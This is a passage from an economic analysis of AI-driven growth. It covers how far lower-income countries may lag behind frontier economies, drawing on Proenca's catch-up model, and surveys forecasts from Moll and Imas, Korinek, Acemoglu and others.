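| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |
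| 18% a year | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 30% a year | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |

None of these countries gets poorer. A country that stays 20 years behind a frontier growing by 30% a year also grows by 30% a year, and reaches the frontier's present income in 20 years. But to keep its income at 67% of the frontier's, it would have to cut its lag from 20 years to about 18 months, or to about four years if the frontier grew by 10% a year. The channels that have carried know-how so far, such as returning refugees, foreign subsidiaries and apprenticeships, took years or decades to change what a country exported.

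*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Proenca, Coefficient Giving, 2026) applies this reasoning to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. In its model, people and machines each do some of the tasks that produce output. AI raises the machines' share along an S-shaped curve, which poorer countries follow later. The central scenario assumes that frontier economies take 15 years to automate fully and then grow by 18% a year, and that poorer countries are ten years behind.

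After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag, close to the table's figure for ten years at 18%. Proenca puts the present value of the lost income at $1.2 quadrillion, about eleven times what the world produces in a year. Cutting the lag by one year would be worth about $42.6 trillion.

The ten-year figure comes from a review by Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years later. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology once it arrives has been widening, so Proenca considers ten years conservative.

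He also derives the lag from costs. If a machine costs ten times as much relative to a worker in a poor country as in a rich one, and machines halve in cost every three years, the poor country adopts it about ten years later. At a hundred times, the lag would be about 20 years. Low wages are part of the reason machines cost relatively more in poor countries. In his example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces earns $65,000, but loses money in Lilongwe, where the worker earns $2,000.

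In this account, a lack of know-how only raises the cost of using machines, and falling prices eventually overcome it. Proenca considers the objection that AI might remove such barriers, for example by doing the work of chemical engineers that a plant in Nigeria cannot find. He calls this a reason for hope but doubts it will outweigh low wages, expensive capital, missing infrastructure and economies with little office work. He does not estimate the size of this effect, and the know-how barrier is the part of his model that agents are most likely to change.

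The growth researcher Rasmus Andersen raised the opposite objection. Many countries never completed earlier transitions, and electrification is still incomplete in much of the world, so assuming a fixed lag may be too optimistic. Proenca accepts this and points out that the gap would be larger if poor countries ended up at a lower level. A capability at zero has this effect in the complexity school's formula, since a country that never gets it never reaches the frontier's output.

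What happens after the 25 years also depends on know-how. Proenca describes several possible futures. In one, the AI boost fades and poor countries catch up once the frontier has slowed. Only one other has the gap closing while growth stays high. In that future, growth comes from ideas that poor countries can copy for free, but Hidalgo and Hausmann argue that such copying is rarely free.

### What forecasters expect now

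In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue that a capabilities explosion is already happening but will not soon bring double-digit growth. They consider 4% to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. Even that would be a huge change, since an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. Moll and Imas have bet that American income per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

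Moll and Imas list five assumptions that all have to hold for double-digit growth. First, automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. Second, people have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, which fails if some goods still need messy jobs or scarce materials. Third, somebody has to buy the output and invest in making it. Fourth, AI must not cause destructive cyber incidents. Fifth, AI has to automate research. Missing know-how matters most for the first two, because a messy job is often one that nobody has managed to describe. Moll and Imas also argue that AI differs from a million new workers joining the economy, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu treat it much like that.

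If each of the five assumptions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only about 17% of the time. The complexity school is pessimistic because it multiplies probabilities in this way, and the calculation has the same weakness here. The assumptions probably hold or fail together, and one that is half true may remove only part of the growth.

Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030 but don't assign probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. The median answers from their survey of 10,980 American adults imply something close to the substantial scenario.

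The model does not include fast progress in robotics, so it assumes that people keep doing hands-on work. It also assumes that displaced office workers take time to find a job in another occupation but then earn the same as everyone else there. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician is as good as other electricians on the first day, which probably makes growth in the extreme scenario too high.

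The economist Daron Acemoglu has one of the lower forecasts. He expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect about 0.7 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both forecasts use the same formula with different inputs. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Acemoglu's low figure rests partly on an unusually explicit assumption about know-how, that AI learns poorly in tasks that depend heavily on context. He made the forecast in 2024, before agents could work on their own for long periods. The customer-support study and TasteVal suggest that models can learn such tasks where there are records or quick feedback. His assumption therefore now looks too strong for office work, but it is still unclear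 whether it holds for work that leaves neither.

At the other end, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones's work on weak links, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest scenario Jones considers reaches 13% by then. The blogger accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier, so the two forecasts differ largely over when automation will remove the last weak links.

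In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to suppose that by 2030 AI works at the level of highly competent chief executives and robots do every task in autonomous factories. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Even in this scenario, AI experts forecast growth of only about 5% a year in 2050, and economists forecast less, according to Coefficient Giving. AI would already have nearly all the know-how it could need, so these forecasters must expect something else to hold growth back or doubt that such abilities would spread quickly.

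Growth models may not be a reliable guide in either direction at such speeds. The American Enterprise Institute's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who calculates that a decade of 20% growth would bring about 90 years' worth of progress. He doubts that economists can extrapolate so far from anything they have observed. In the twentieth century, people had 90 years to learn the trades that came with that much progress, and most did so by entering a new trade when they were young. A decade would be too short for a new generation to do this, so agents would have to supply most of the know-how, or people would have to change trades several times.
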